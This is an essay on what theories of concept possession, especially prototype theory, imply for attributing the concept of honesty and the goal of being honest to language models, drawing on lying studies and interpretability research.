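# What theories of concept possession imply for attributing goals to language models

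## What is a concept, and does having a goal require one?

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to be honest, and researchers who evaluate them want to know whether the training worked. Whether a given model values honesty depends partly on how it behaves and what goes on inside it. It also depends on what it takes to have a concept, which philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about.

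The sentence claims both that the model has the concept of honesty and that this concept functions as a goal in its behavior. (Philosophers write the concept's name in capitals, HONESTY, to distinguish it from honesty itself.) One claim can be true of a person without the other. A con artist has HONESTY and uses it daily to work out what an honest person would say and imitate it, but does not value honesty at all. If an evaluation shows only that a model can tell honest answers from dishonest ones, the model could still be like the con artist.

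People who attribute goals to a language model are also applying a concept of their own, GOAL, which they learned from talk about human beings and apply less confidently to dogs, companies and thermostats. Whether it applies to a language model depends both on facts about the model and on what determines which things the concept covers, perhaps resemblance to typical cases or a theory of how minds work. Every account of concepts therefore bears both on whether the model has the concept HONESTY and on whether anything in the model counts as a goal in our sense. If the model does have HONESTY, whether that concept steers its behaviour is largely a matter for experiment.

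### Concepts, conceptions and attitudes

A concept is the component of a thought that lets a thinker think about a kind, a property or an individual as such. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can reuse them to think that birds sing or that bats fly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), someone can be unaware that George Orwell is Eric Blair because they have two concepts of the same man. Similarly, suppose that in some set of conversations the honest answers are exactly the ones that human raters approve. A system that picks out the approved answers would also pick out the honest ones, but might never represent them as honest.

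Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Some take it to be a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language, and this is the default view in cognitive science. Others take it to be an ability, such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them. A third group identifies concepts with abstract objects, the meanings that words express and thinkers grasp. Here, *concept possession* means whatever a thinker must be able to do, or be like, to have a given concept, which covers all three views. The choice of view affects where to look for evidence. If HONESTY is an ability, good enough behavioural tests could show that a model has it, whereas someone who takes it to be a representation will want to find it among the model's internal states.

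*Concepts* (Shea 2024), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes a concept from a *conception*. A conception is the body of information that a thinker associates with a concept, including typical features, remembered examples, bits of theory, images and feelings. Conceptions differ between people and can contain serious mistakes. Someone who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles is mistaken about arthritis only because their concept is still a concept of arthritis. Two people who argue over whether a white lie is dishonest have different conceptions of honesty, but they share the concept, or they would not be disagreeing about the same thing. So a model whose conception of honesty is odd by human standards may still have the concept HONESTY. How odd the conception can become before the model no longer has the concept depends on which account of concepts one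 accepts.

*Content* is what a thought, goal or internal state is about, and it determines when the thought is true or the goal is satisfied. The belief that an answer is honest is true if the answer is honest, and the desire that it be honest is satisfied under the same condition. Belief and desire are *propositional attitudes*. *Davidson on Believers* (Roskies, 2015) explains that having a propositional attitude means standing in some appropriate relation to a proposition, such as hoping, wanting, fearing or believing. On the representational view, a state's causal role determines which attitude it is. For example, a belief that a draft is dishonest represents how things are, and it leads to a revision only when combined with a desire for honesty.

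### Whether wanting something requires the concept of it

The argument that goals require concepts starts from the premise that wanting that p is a relation to the proposition that p. Propositions are made up of concepts, and nobody can stand in that relation to a proposition without having the concepts in it. So whoever wants that p has the concepts in p, and a model that wants its answers to be honest has the concept HONESTY. Roskies finds the underlying view, that a creature's concepts limit what it can think, in a range of thinkers from Frege to Fodor.

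One can dispute the premise about parts. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker identified a proposition with a set of possible worlds, roughly all the ways things might be on which it is true. A set of worlds contains no concepts, so on this view a system could want its answers to be honest simply by being disposed to bring about worlds in which they are, whether or not it thought of them as honest. However, the view has trouble with Orwell and Blair. Because Orwell is Blair, the worlds in which Orwell writes novels are the worlds in which Blair does, so the set of worlds cannot by itself explain how someone could believe one thing and not the other. Daniel Dennett raised a different doubt about the premise. He observed that it may make good sense to describe a chess program as thinking that it should get its queen out early, although no representation inside the program has that content. This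 suggests interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only limits what a model can want. A model that lacks the concept HONESTY might still want its answers to win approval or to agree with standard reference works, and it would behave well as long as those things coincided with honesty.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson set a much stricter requirement. He held that a creature has no propositional attitudes unless it has the concept of belief. Roskies reconstructs the argument in three steps. Anything with propositional attitudes has beliefs. Anything with beliefs has the concept of belief, because a believer must understand that it could be mistaken, and so must grasp the contrast between true and false belief. Anything with the concept of belief has language, because that contrast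 emerges only when creatures interpret one another's speech. It follows that animals, which lack language, have no beliefs or desires.

Roskies can find no single reading of "concept of belief" on which every step of Davidson's argument is true. Developmental psychologists often credit children with the concept when they can attribute a false belief to someone else, which is usually thought to happen at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I want the green monkey!", and it is hard to deny that they want it. Some experimenters hold that infants understand false belief much earlier, before they can talk; if so, the concept does not depend on language. Davidson also suggested a less demanding mark of the concept, the capacity for surprise, but a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn is evidence against him here too. Five-month-old infants watched two toys go behind a screen,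 one after the other, and looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one. The infants seem to have been surprised even though they had no language.

The usual dispute is about creatures without words, but language models produce fluent text. Davidson took having a language to mean being able to express one's thoughts and to understand the speech and attitudes of others, so fluent text would not settle whether a model has a language in his sense. He also doubted that a machine confined to text could mean anything by it.

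Davidson's demand looks too strong as a condition on having any goal, but something close to it does hold for honesty. Being honest is, roughly, saying what one believes, so a person who says something false in good faith is not being dishonest. A thinker who cannot distinguish what is false from what the speaker believes is false has at best a concept of accuracy. HONESTY therefore probably requires the concept of belief, even if wanting a green monkey does not.

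Davidson also raised a problem about evidence. Suppose we say that a dog knows its master is home. If the master is Mr Smith, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle such a question. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that speech does not guarantee a correct interpretation either. This reply defends attributing thoughts to dogs, but it is also a reason to be wary of a chatbot's statements about its own honesty, which are further evidence that needs interpreting. Hans-Johann Glock (2000) takes a middle position, on which animals can have simple thoughts, but the rich vocabulary we use to ascribe them has connections that go beyond anything in the animal. The word "honesty" is especially rich in this sense.

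### Goals without concepts

Much goal-directed behaviour doesn't seem to require concepts. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, and it compensates for an open window. It brings the room towards a particular outcome without having the concept TEMPERATURE. Foraging animals are a more interesting case. Roskies points to ecological studies in which their choices approach the optimum that decision theory prescribes. Some birds hide food and recover more than 10,000 caches in a season. In experiments on one such species, the birds retrieved perishable items first, and birds that had stolen from others moved their own food if another bird had watched them hide it.

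Philosophers disagree about whether these birds have concepts. Robert Brandom compares animal representations to thermometers, which respond reliably to a feature of their surroundings but draw no inferences from it. The comparison seems strained for a bird that combines information about place, freshness and onlookers. But we don't need to settle that dispute to say that the bird has the goal of keeping its food.

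The literature on *nonconceptual content* offers a way to describe such cases. Its central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), is that a mental state can represent the world even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. For example, Shea notes that English speakers hear a categorical difference between /r/ and /l/ without needing a concept of either sound. A stronger claim is that a creature with no concepts at all could be in states with content. Bermúdez and Macpherson (1998), in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, call this the Autonomy Principle and observe that many people who accept nonconceptual content reject it. A language model might have some concepts but lack the concept HONESTY, and track honest answers nonconceptually. Or it might have no concepts, in which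 case only someone who accepts the Autonomy Principle can credit it with contentful states.

We therefore need two notions of goal. A *minimal goal* is an outcome towards which a system regulates its behaviour, whether or not the system has concepts. A *conceptual goal* is a propositional attitude that disposes its holder to bring about its content, which consists of concepts the holder has. The thermostat has a minimal goal, and a patient who has resolved to be honest with her doctor has a conceptual one. A *value* is a lasting standard or preference that ranks outcomes and shapes which goals its holder adopts. Saying that a model values honesty attributes such a standard or preference to it, not just the goal of being honest in one conversation.

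A model could have only a minimal goal of honesty. Training has pushed its outputs towards accurate statements, and it corrects itself when it drifts, all without any thought of honesty. This might go unnoticed in ordinary use but could matter in unfamiliar cases, such as when a user asks for a series of true statements arranged to mislead. What a model with the minimal goal does then depends on which features of text its regulation responds to, and it may respond only to accuracy. A model with the conceptual goal could recognise the series as dishonest and would have a motive to refuse.

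*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a related distinction that Patrick Butlin draws between agency and desire. On his account, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent, integrated set of them through learning. Millière and Buckner think that many agents built on language models arguably meet the condition for agency, but that most don't meet the conditions for desire because designers specify their goals.

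### The generality constraint

If a conceptual goal requires concepts, we need a way to distinguish having a concept from merely responding reliably to a kind of thing. The best-known candidate is the *generality constraint*, which the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. According to it, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, a reader who can think that the witness in a story is honest and the guard is cruel can also think that the guard is honest and the witness is cruel. She can also think that the guard is both honest and cruel, perhaps because he tells his prisoners exactly how he is about to hurt them. A system that had learned to treat "honest" as just another term of praise would have trouble with this combination, which would be a reason to doubt that it had the concept HONESTY.

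Evans pictured the thought that the guard is honest as lying where two series of thoughts cross. One series contains the thinker's possible thoughts that something is honest, and the other contains the thinker's possible thoughts about the guard. He made an exception for predicates that do not suit their subjects, as in "Caesar is prime", and conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that actual thinking only roughly meets. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, argue that his formula is a template, which yields a definite claim only once we specify what sort of ability is at issue, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many recombinations the thinker has to manage. Strict settings for all three may rule out normal human beings, while loose ones make the constraint plausible but leave it ruling out hardly anything. *The generality of particular thought* (2010)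 also objects to arguments for Evans's strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one.

Elisabeth Camp, writing about animal thought, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger reading of the ability to combine old elements in new ways. On the weaker reading, a system need only be disposed to form a new combination when it meets the corresponding stimulus. An animal that can represent a fruit as green and a bug as blue passes if it would represent a fruit as blue on seeing a blue one, even if it would never do so otherwise and could do nothing useful with the representation. On the stronger reading, the thinker must be able to recombine elements relatively independently of what is in front of it.

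For a chatbot, the stimulus is the prompt. If a user types a sentence about an honest guard, the model will process it, so the weaker reading is easy to satisfy. The stronger reading fits goals better. Most conversations never mention honesty, but a model whose conceptual goal is honesty still has to apply the concept in them. When writing a sales pitch, for example, it has to form something like the thought that a sentence is dishonest, and then change the sentence.

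### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights to improve its performance at one task. Given the tokens so far, it must assign a probability to each token that could come next:

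P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For example, a good model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". To generate text, the system chooses a likely next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" come to carry information about the class. Researchers examine these intermediate numbers, called *activations*, when they look inside a model for a belief, a concept or a goal.

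Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then using human rankings of its responses to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model has HONESTY, it may well have acquired the concept in pretraining, since people often write about who lied to whom. A disposition to be honest is more likely to come from post-training.

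The objective that shaped a system doesn't completely describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a language model only predicts tokens because pretraining rewards only token prediction. That inference also leaves out post-training. Rejecting it doesn't establish that the model has concepts or goals. To find that out, one has to study the trained model.

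A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate its use with grammatical number. If a probe can tell from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers erase or alter the information and check whether the model still makes verbs agree with their subjects. In a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues, erasing it impaired agreement. The same two tests apply to honesty. A probe that separates honest from dishonest answers shows that the activations carry the difference, but an intervention is needed to show that the difference affects what the model writes. Even then, the internal state counts as a representation only if it can be mistaken, so a theory must still explain what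 would make it mistaken. One explanation comes from teleosemantics, the view that a state is about whatever selection, learning or design has shaped it to track or bring about.

Work on the internals of models also bears on the generality constraint. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that, in certain tasks, language models use abstract "binding ID" vectors in their activations to track which attribute belongs to whom. Such a mechanism could attach "honest" to the guard as easily as to the witness. In behavioural tests on artificial data, standard transformers were almost perfect at placing known words in familiar grammatical structures, which is the kind of recombination in the witness and guard example. They did very badly on structures absent from their training, although later work traced part of that failure to quirks in the tests. These results make it plausible that models meet the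 constraint on Camp's weaker reading, but they do not show whether a model recombines its concepts unprompted.

### Four accounts of having a concept

Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term that could be defined narrowly or richly. A narrow definition would require only a capacity for general-purpose combination, so young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts. A rich definition might also require working memory, goal-sensitive attention and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and fewer systems would qualify.

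Philosophers once hoped to define each concept, but their definitions have a poor record, and four other accounts now offer more specific answers. According to prototype theory, a concept is a weighted set of typical features and applies to things in proportion to their similarity to that set. According to theory-theory, a concept gets its identity from its place in a body of causal and explanatory beliefs, much as a term does in a scientific theory. Inferentialists, who follow Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, hold that to have a concept is to be answerable to norms about what follows from applying it, what justifies applying it and what it rules out. According to conceptual role semantics, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed, a concept gets its identity from the causal role it actually plays in perception, reasoning and action.

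## If concepts are prototypes, is sorting cases as people do enough?

Prototype theory grew out of experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the early 1970s. In one of them, 200 American college students rated how good an example of furniture various things were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Chairs and sofas ranked highest, a love seat tenth, a lamp thirty-first and a telephone sixtieth. Such ratings correlate with other behaviour. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm it of a less typical bird, and they name typical birds more often when asked to list a few.

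These differences are a problem for the view that a concept is a definition. On that view, as Rosch and Mervis (1975) describe it, a category has a simple set of defining features, and everything with those features is a full and equal member. Rosch held that some natural categories are instead organised around their clearest cases, with better and poorer examples around them. The members need not all share any one feature. Wittgenstein had made the same point about games. Chess, football and patience resemble one another in various ways, but it is hard to find a feature that all games share.

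Later versions of the theory, such as the psychologist James Hampton's, treat the prototype as a bundle of weighted features instead of a single best example. To decide whether a concept applies to a case x, add up the weights of the features that x has and compare the sum with a threshold t:

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x), and the concept applies if S(x) ≥ t

Here fᵢ(x) is 1 if x has feature i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. A robin flies, sings, has feathers and is small, so it scores high for BIRD. A penguin scores lower but still reaches the threshold. People disagree about cases near the threshold, such as whether a telephone is furniture.

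If having a concept means having such weights and a threshold, they will show in how a thinker sorts and ranks cases. A system that sorts and ranks cases as people do then has the concept, or a very similar one. This is convenient for evaluating language models, because sorting is easy to test.

The ratings alone do not establish prototype theory, however. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis pointed out in 1999 that people who rate robins as "birdier" than ostriches also say, when asked, that being a bird is all or nothing. People even rate 3 as a better odd number than 447, although they know what makes a number odd. So typicality effects can occur even when a concept has a definition. Exemplar theory also offers a rival explanation of these effects, in which people remember particular instances and compare new cases with them. The ratings do establish that people carry information about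 typical cases and use it when they sort.

### What people count as a lie

In 1981, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay applied the theory to the English word "lie", which is about as close as this kind of research has come to studying honesty. They proposed a prototype with three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They then wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these features being present or absent. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, reprints lightly adapted versions of all eight. In one, a man denies having eaten a cake that he did eat, so all three features are present. In another, a nurse who has muddled two patients' charts tells the doctor the wrong operation. The statement is false, but the nurse neither believes it to be false nor intends to deceive.

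Readers said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that other people would agree. Coleman and Kay turned the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for readers who could not tell. According to Adha's doctoral dissertation, 71 native speakers of American English at a Californian university took part, and 67 gave valid responses.

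A Japanese blog post, hellog〜英語史ブログ's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), quotes Coleman and Kay's summary of their results. The story with all three features scored by far the highest, and the story with none scored by far the lowest. Coleman and Kay also compared the nineteen pairs in which one story had all the other's features and at least one more. In all nineteen, most readers gave the story with more features the higher score, and eighteen of the differences were significant at the .01 level. Believed falsity mattered most, followed by intent to deceive and then actual falsity.

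That is good evidence that all three features count, and do so unequally. It is weaker evidence that lying comes in degrees, because the scale mixes readers' own verdicts with their confidence about other people's. A mean score of 4 or 5 might mean that readers disagreed with one another or expected disagreement, rather than that they thought the character had half lied.

### Two sorters who agree about typical lies

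Suppose, as an invented example, that people weight believed falsity at 0.5, intent to deceive at 0.3 and actual falsity at 0.2, while a language model weights them at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Both call a statement a lie if it scores at least 0.5. They would then classify five of Coleman and Kay's stories as follows.

| Story | Features present | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie: a man denies eating the cake he ate | all three | 1.0 | 1.0 |
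| Polite lie: a guest praises a dismal dinner without expecting anyone to believe it | believed false, actually false | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Honest mistake: the nurse muddles the charts | actually false | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lie that comes true: a girl says she is ill to avoid a test, and turns out to be ill | believed false, intent to deceive | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Misleading truth: a woman says her ex-boyfriend has been ill, which is true, to hide that she saw him last night | intent to deceive | 0.3 | 0.2 |

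The model and the people agree about the ordinary lie and the polite lie. They disagree about the nurse's mistake, which only the model counts as a lie, and the girl's claim, which only the people count as one. The model would get a perfect score on a test built from typical lies, because the features occur together in those cases and any sensible weights yield the same verdict. For the same reason, training on typical lies would not favor the people's weights over the model's.

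The difference may not change the model's own conduct. When a speaker is deciding what to say, it takes whatever it believes to be false to be false in fact, so from its point of view the two features occur together. The model would therefore score any statement it believes false at 0.8 or higher, and if it avoids what it counts as lies, it will avoid that statement, just as a person would. The odd weights would matter when it judged other speakers or its own earlier answers. It might report that it had lied when it had only been wrong, and someone who relied on such reports would get a false picture of its honesty.

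The misleading truth is a different problem because neither party counts it as a lie, yet most of us would still call it dishonest. LIE and HONESTY are different concepts, and a prototype of honesty would presumably give more weight to what the speaker is trying to make the listener believe. A model could match people's use of "lie" exactly and still have a poor grasp of honesty.

### Which people?

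The invented model sorts cases differently from Coleman and Kay's Californians, but much as some other people do. Adha put the eight stories to Indonesian speakers and analysed 102 responses. The Indonesian speakers gave the nurse's mistake a mean score of 4.59, whereas the means from American, Arab and Hungarian respondents had ranged from 1.94 to 2.97. They gave the story of the girl who turned out to be ill only 3.27, compared with 4.67 to 5.95 in the other groups.

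One can estimate each feature's weight from Adha's eight means by comparing the stories that have the feature with those that lack it. Actual falsity raises the mean score by about 3.1 points, intent to deceive by 1.4 and believed falsity by 0.7. Scaled to add up to 1, these give weights of roughly 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14, close to the invented model's. Adha suggests that belief may play no part in the Indonesian word *bohong*, but a small weight for belief fits the means about as well. This is because the story with more features still scores higher in all nineteen of Coleman and Kay's comparisons, though in one the difference is only 3.27 to 3.22.

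Some of the gap may come from how people read the stories. One Indonesian respondent explained that the nurse had pretended to know the answer, a kind of pretence that Coleman and Kay had meant to leave out. But the order also varies outside Indonesia. In the replications that Adha's dissertation reviews, Japanese speakers also put actual falsity first, though the sample was small. Ecuadorian Spanish speakers put belief first and intent last, while speakers of Meccan Arabic gave the same order as Americans.

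English speakers do not all sort cases the same way either. According to Turri and Turri, the prototype view of lying implies that no particular feature is necessary for a statement to be a lie. In a 2015 experiment they told people about Jacob, who tries to mislead federal agents about where his friend is and accidentally tells them the truth. About ten per cent chose the answer that Jacob lied over the answer that he only thinks he lied. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann thought the wording had pushed people towards the second answer. When they reworded the options, 81 per cent said that Jacob had lied, or 58 per cent if the wording drew attention to the truth of what he said. If rewording can change the figure that much, any feature weights inferred from a questionnaire partly reflect how its questions are worded.

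"Sorting cases as people do" therefore covers more than one standard. A model trained on text from many communities might weight the features of lying as no community does, or might change its weighting with the language of the conversation. A prototype theorist can accept this and say that there are several closely related concepts of lying, but an evaluator would then have to say which one the model is supposed to have.

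### Do language models have human-like categories?

Researchers have looked for prototype structure inside language models, mostly with everyday categories such as birds and furniture. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from two of Rosch's studies and a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They compared these data with the embeddings of more than 40 models. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a word. They used a standard algorithm to group the items by the similarity of their embeddings, then measured how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model beat chance, with an average score of about 0.45 for embeddings at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large,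 an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

The models matched people much less closely on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's ratings of how typical each item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The layers that separated the categories best tended to match the typicality ratings less well.

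Taken at face value, this counts against crediting models with human prototypes, since the models have the category boundaries without the gradient of typicality inside them. But a model might also store typicality in ways other than the closeness between two words. "Penguin" could be near "bird" because the words appear in similar articles, while the model stores information about flying and singing elsewhere and uses it when someone asks. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so the study excludes closed frontier models.

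Models do better when the concept is elicited differently. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description and asked for the word it described, after showing them worked examples for other words. LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly the intended word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24. In a variant, Xu and colleagues paired the description with a nonsense label and then asked about that same description. With no other examples in the prompt, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word, so it was not simply copying from the prompt.

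They then used the internal representation that the model had formed from each description to predict human judgments. Similarities between these representations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how alike pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older set of word embeddings. When people had to pick the odd one out of three objects, the representations predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for FastText and 33 per cent for guessing. This does not contradict Shani and colleagues, because similarity between pairs is not the same as typicality within a category. But it does suggest that a model's conceptual structure is easier to detect when the model has inferred a concept from context than when it is given a single word. If a model's embedding of "honest" looked little like our prototype, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model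 lacks that prototype.

### Moral categories

Two studies from 2026 come closer to values. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) start from moral foundations theory, which divides human morality into five partly distinct dimensions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each dimension, they gave the models short moral scenarios and subtracted the average activations for contrasting scenarios from the average for relevant ones to get a direction in the model's activations. They then gave the models Reddit posts that human readers had labelled and measured how far each post's activations lay along each direction.

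That measurement and the prototype rule both multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In the measurement, the features are activations rather than anything a person would recognise, and the researchers computed the weights, so the match does not show that the model itself decides by such a sum. But the shared arithmetic explains why prototype theory fits this kind of research so well.

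Yu and colleagues tested seven base models and their post-trained versions. All five directions distinguished the relevant posts from a baseline in all seven base models, though some of the differences were slight. In every case, a relevant post would outscore a baseline post more than 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model acquires its moral concepts, such as they are, in pretraining. The effects of post-training varied. It sharpened care in one Llama model and blurred all five dimensions in one Qwen model. Adding a direction to a model's activations also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, almost in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and dimension. So the directions affect what models say about morality. But honesty is not among the five foundations, and answering a questionnaire is very different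 from being in a situation where a lie would be advantageous.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish different kinds of good. They took 17 actions, from very wrong to very virtuous, and wrote each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the two were correlated in many open models, including Qwen2.5 7B (0.46). When rating grammar on a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen gave −3.77 to a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water. The confusion went in one direction only, since bad grammar hardly affected the moral ratings.

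In a second set of sentences, the same actions took place near objects of various prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. This time closed models were affected too. GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept grammar separate from morality, but their ratings of economic value correlated with the morality of the action at 0.46 and 0.28. This half of the study is less secure, because Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices rather than people's estimates, and people might also give a lower value to a watch mentioned alongside a crime. Moral information had evidently been interfering with the other judgments, since reversing the moral direction inside three open models made both their grammar ratings and their price ratings more accurate. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

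In the terms of prototype theory, these models give moral goodness some weight in GRAMMATICAL, where people give it none. A model could similarly give kindness some weight in HONEST. It would then have trouble classifying the previous section's honest but cruel guard, and might rate a comforting falsehood as more honest than it is. It would still do well on ordinary examples, because honesty and other good qualities mostly go together in them.

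### Pet fish and honest mistakes

The best-known objection to prototype theory is that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. Anyone who has the concepts PET and FISH can think about pet fish, and what the combined concept applies to depends on what its parts apply to. But the typical pet is a dog or a cat, the typical fish is something like a trout, and the typical pet fish is a guppy. If a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, neither averaging the scores nor taking the lower one will give it a high score as a pet fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised the problem in 1981, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used it to argue against the theory as a whole, concluding that concepts are not prototypes.

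Hampton replies that prototypes do combine, but by a more complicated process. People first pool the features of both concepts, then drop those that clash (for "pet fish", they drop "cuddly" because fish cannot be cuddly), and finally add what they remember about such things. He also found that people's judgments about combinations are less logical than the objection assumes. For example, people will accept that chess is a sport which is also a game while denying that it is a sport.

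This explains well how people come to expect a pet fish to live in a bowl. It explains less well what makes something a pet fish, because the last step relies on experience with pet fish, and we understand many combinations we have never experienced. For example, nobody has a stored picture of an honest answer given by a retired locksmith to a question about tides, but anybody who has the component concepts knows what would count as one. A more cautious reply is that a concept may have a core that combines with other cores, while the prototype helps us recognise instances quickly. This gives up part of the theory, and it would mean that a model could match our typicality judgments but lack the core.

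"Honest mistake" poses a problem similar to "pet fish". A typical honest statement is true, and a typical mistake has little to do with honesty, but an honest mistake is a falsehood that someone sincerely believes. To understand the phrase, one has to know which feature of honest statements remains when the statement is false. The invented model would have trouble with this because it classifies any false statement as a lie. It could conceivably learn the phrase separately, as an idiom, and use it correctly while still calling the nurse a liar.

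None of this counts against language models as such. Xu and colleagues' models had to combine the words of a description to find the concept, and scrambling the word order made them worse at it, so they were using the description's structure. If models combine concepts well and prototypes combine badly, we have one more reason to think that models have more than a set of prototypes.

### Being wrong about honesty

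The other main objection is that people can have a concept and be badly mistaken about what falls under it. For example, someone can have the concept of arthritis and think that it occurs in muscles. If their concept were just the weighted features they associate with arthritis, their word "arthritis" would mean whatever had those features, including aches in the thigh, and a doctor would have no mistake to correct.

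Similarity to a prototype can be a poor guide to honesty. Many people picture a typical honest person as someone who looks you in the eye, speaks plainly and does not hesitate. A good con artist does all of this, and a nervous witness who is telling the truth may do none of it. Sorting by similarity to that prototype would therefore classify the con artist as honest and the witness as dishonest. Everybody who holds the prototype would agree that this is wrong, so they must have some further idea of what honesty is.

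A defender can reply that the features need not be superficial. If "says what she believes" has a heavy weight, the con artist does not count as honest. This handles the example, but it brings the theory closer to a definition, and the new feature contains the concepts SAY and BELIEVE, which need their own account. Alternatively, the defender can say that the prototype belongs to the thinker's conception of honesty, which may be wrong, while something else fixes what the concept is about. I think most psychologists who work with prototypes could accept that, but then sorting cases as people do would only be evidence of having the concept, not what it is to have it.

 

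The problem also arises when people disagree. If a concept depends on how its features are weighted, then an American and an Indonesian who weight the features of lying differently have different concepts, and they talk past each other when they argue about whether the nurse lied. A prototype theorist can reply that people share a concept to the degree that their prototypes are similar. This has some appeal for language models, where a simple yes or no often seems forced. But to judge how similar two sets of weights are, one must first match their features. The features of LIE involve BELIEVE, so if the model's BELIEVE differs from ours as much as its LIE does, it is unclear what we are comparing.

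### Typical features of wanting

People who ask whether a model wants to be honest are also sorting a case, so prototype theory applies to them too. The philosopher Tim Schroeder has listed what typically goes with a desire. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, or feel an urge to if she can't. She will also find the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use this list to argue that language models have desires. If we treat the list as a prototype, having a desire means meeting enough of its items.

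Suppose, again with invented numbers, that acting, feeling an urge, taking pleasure, paying attention and judging good each weigh 0.2, with a threshold of 0.5. A model that rewrites its dishonest drafts, keeps returning to honesty in its written reasoning and calls honesty good scores 0.6 even if it feels nothing, so by these weights it wants to be honest. A sceptic who gives the urge and the pleasure 0.3 each, and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the other three, gives the same model 0.4 and concludes that it does not want to be honest. The two could agree about everything the model does and everything that happens inside it. They disagree about how much feeling matters to wanting, which no experiment on the model will settle.

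With equal weights, a system could also qualify without acting on the goal. If it felt the urge to be honest, took pleasure in the idea and constantly thought about honesty, it would score 0.6 and count as wanting to be honest, even if it always lied. We do sometimes say that people want to do things they never find the courage to do. But a conceptual goal, as defined earlier, disposes its holder to bring about its content. Someone worried about a model's honesty needs to know whether it has that disposition, so the disposition can't be just one of five optional features.

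On Schroeder's own theory, desire is a state that drives learning from reward, and the items on the list are its effects, not what it consists in. The objection from error explains why one might want such a theory. A chatbot that has learned from human writing how people with desires talk will resemble them in many ways, whatever is going on inside it, much as a whale resembles a fish.

The same gap between sorting and wanting exists for HONESTY. On prototype theory, a model can acquire this concept fairly easily, and the degree to which it has the concept depends on how well its weights match those of some human community. But the weights only determine which things count as honest. Cho and colleagues write that if a model values honesty, honest statements should score highly on its moral axis, and they report that such statements do. The con artist's judgments would also pass that test,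 since he may sincerely rate honesty as good and his trade depends on recognising it. To find out whether a model differs from him, one would have to know whether a high score for "dishonest" makes it change what it was about to write.

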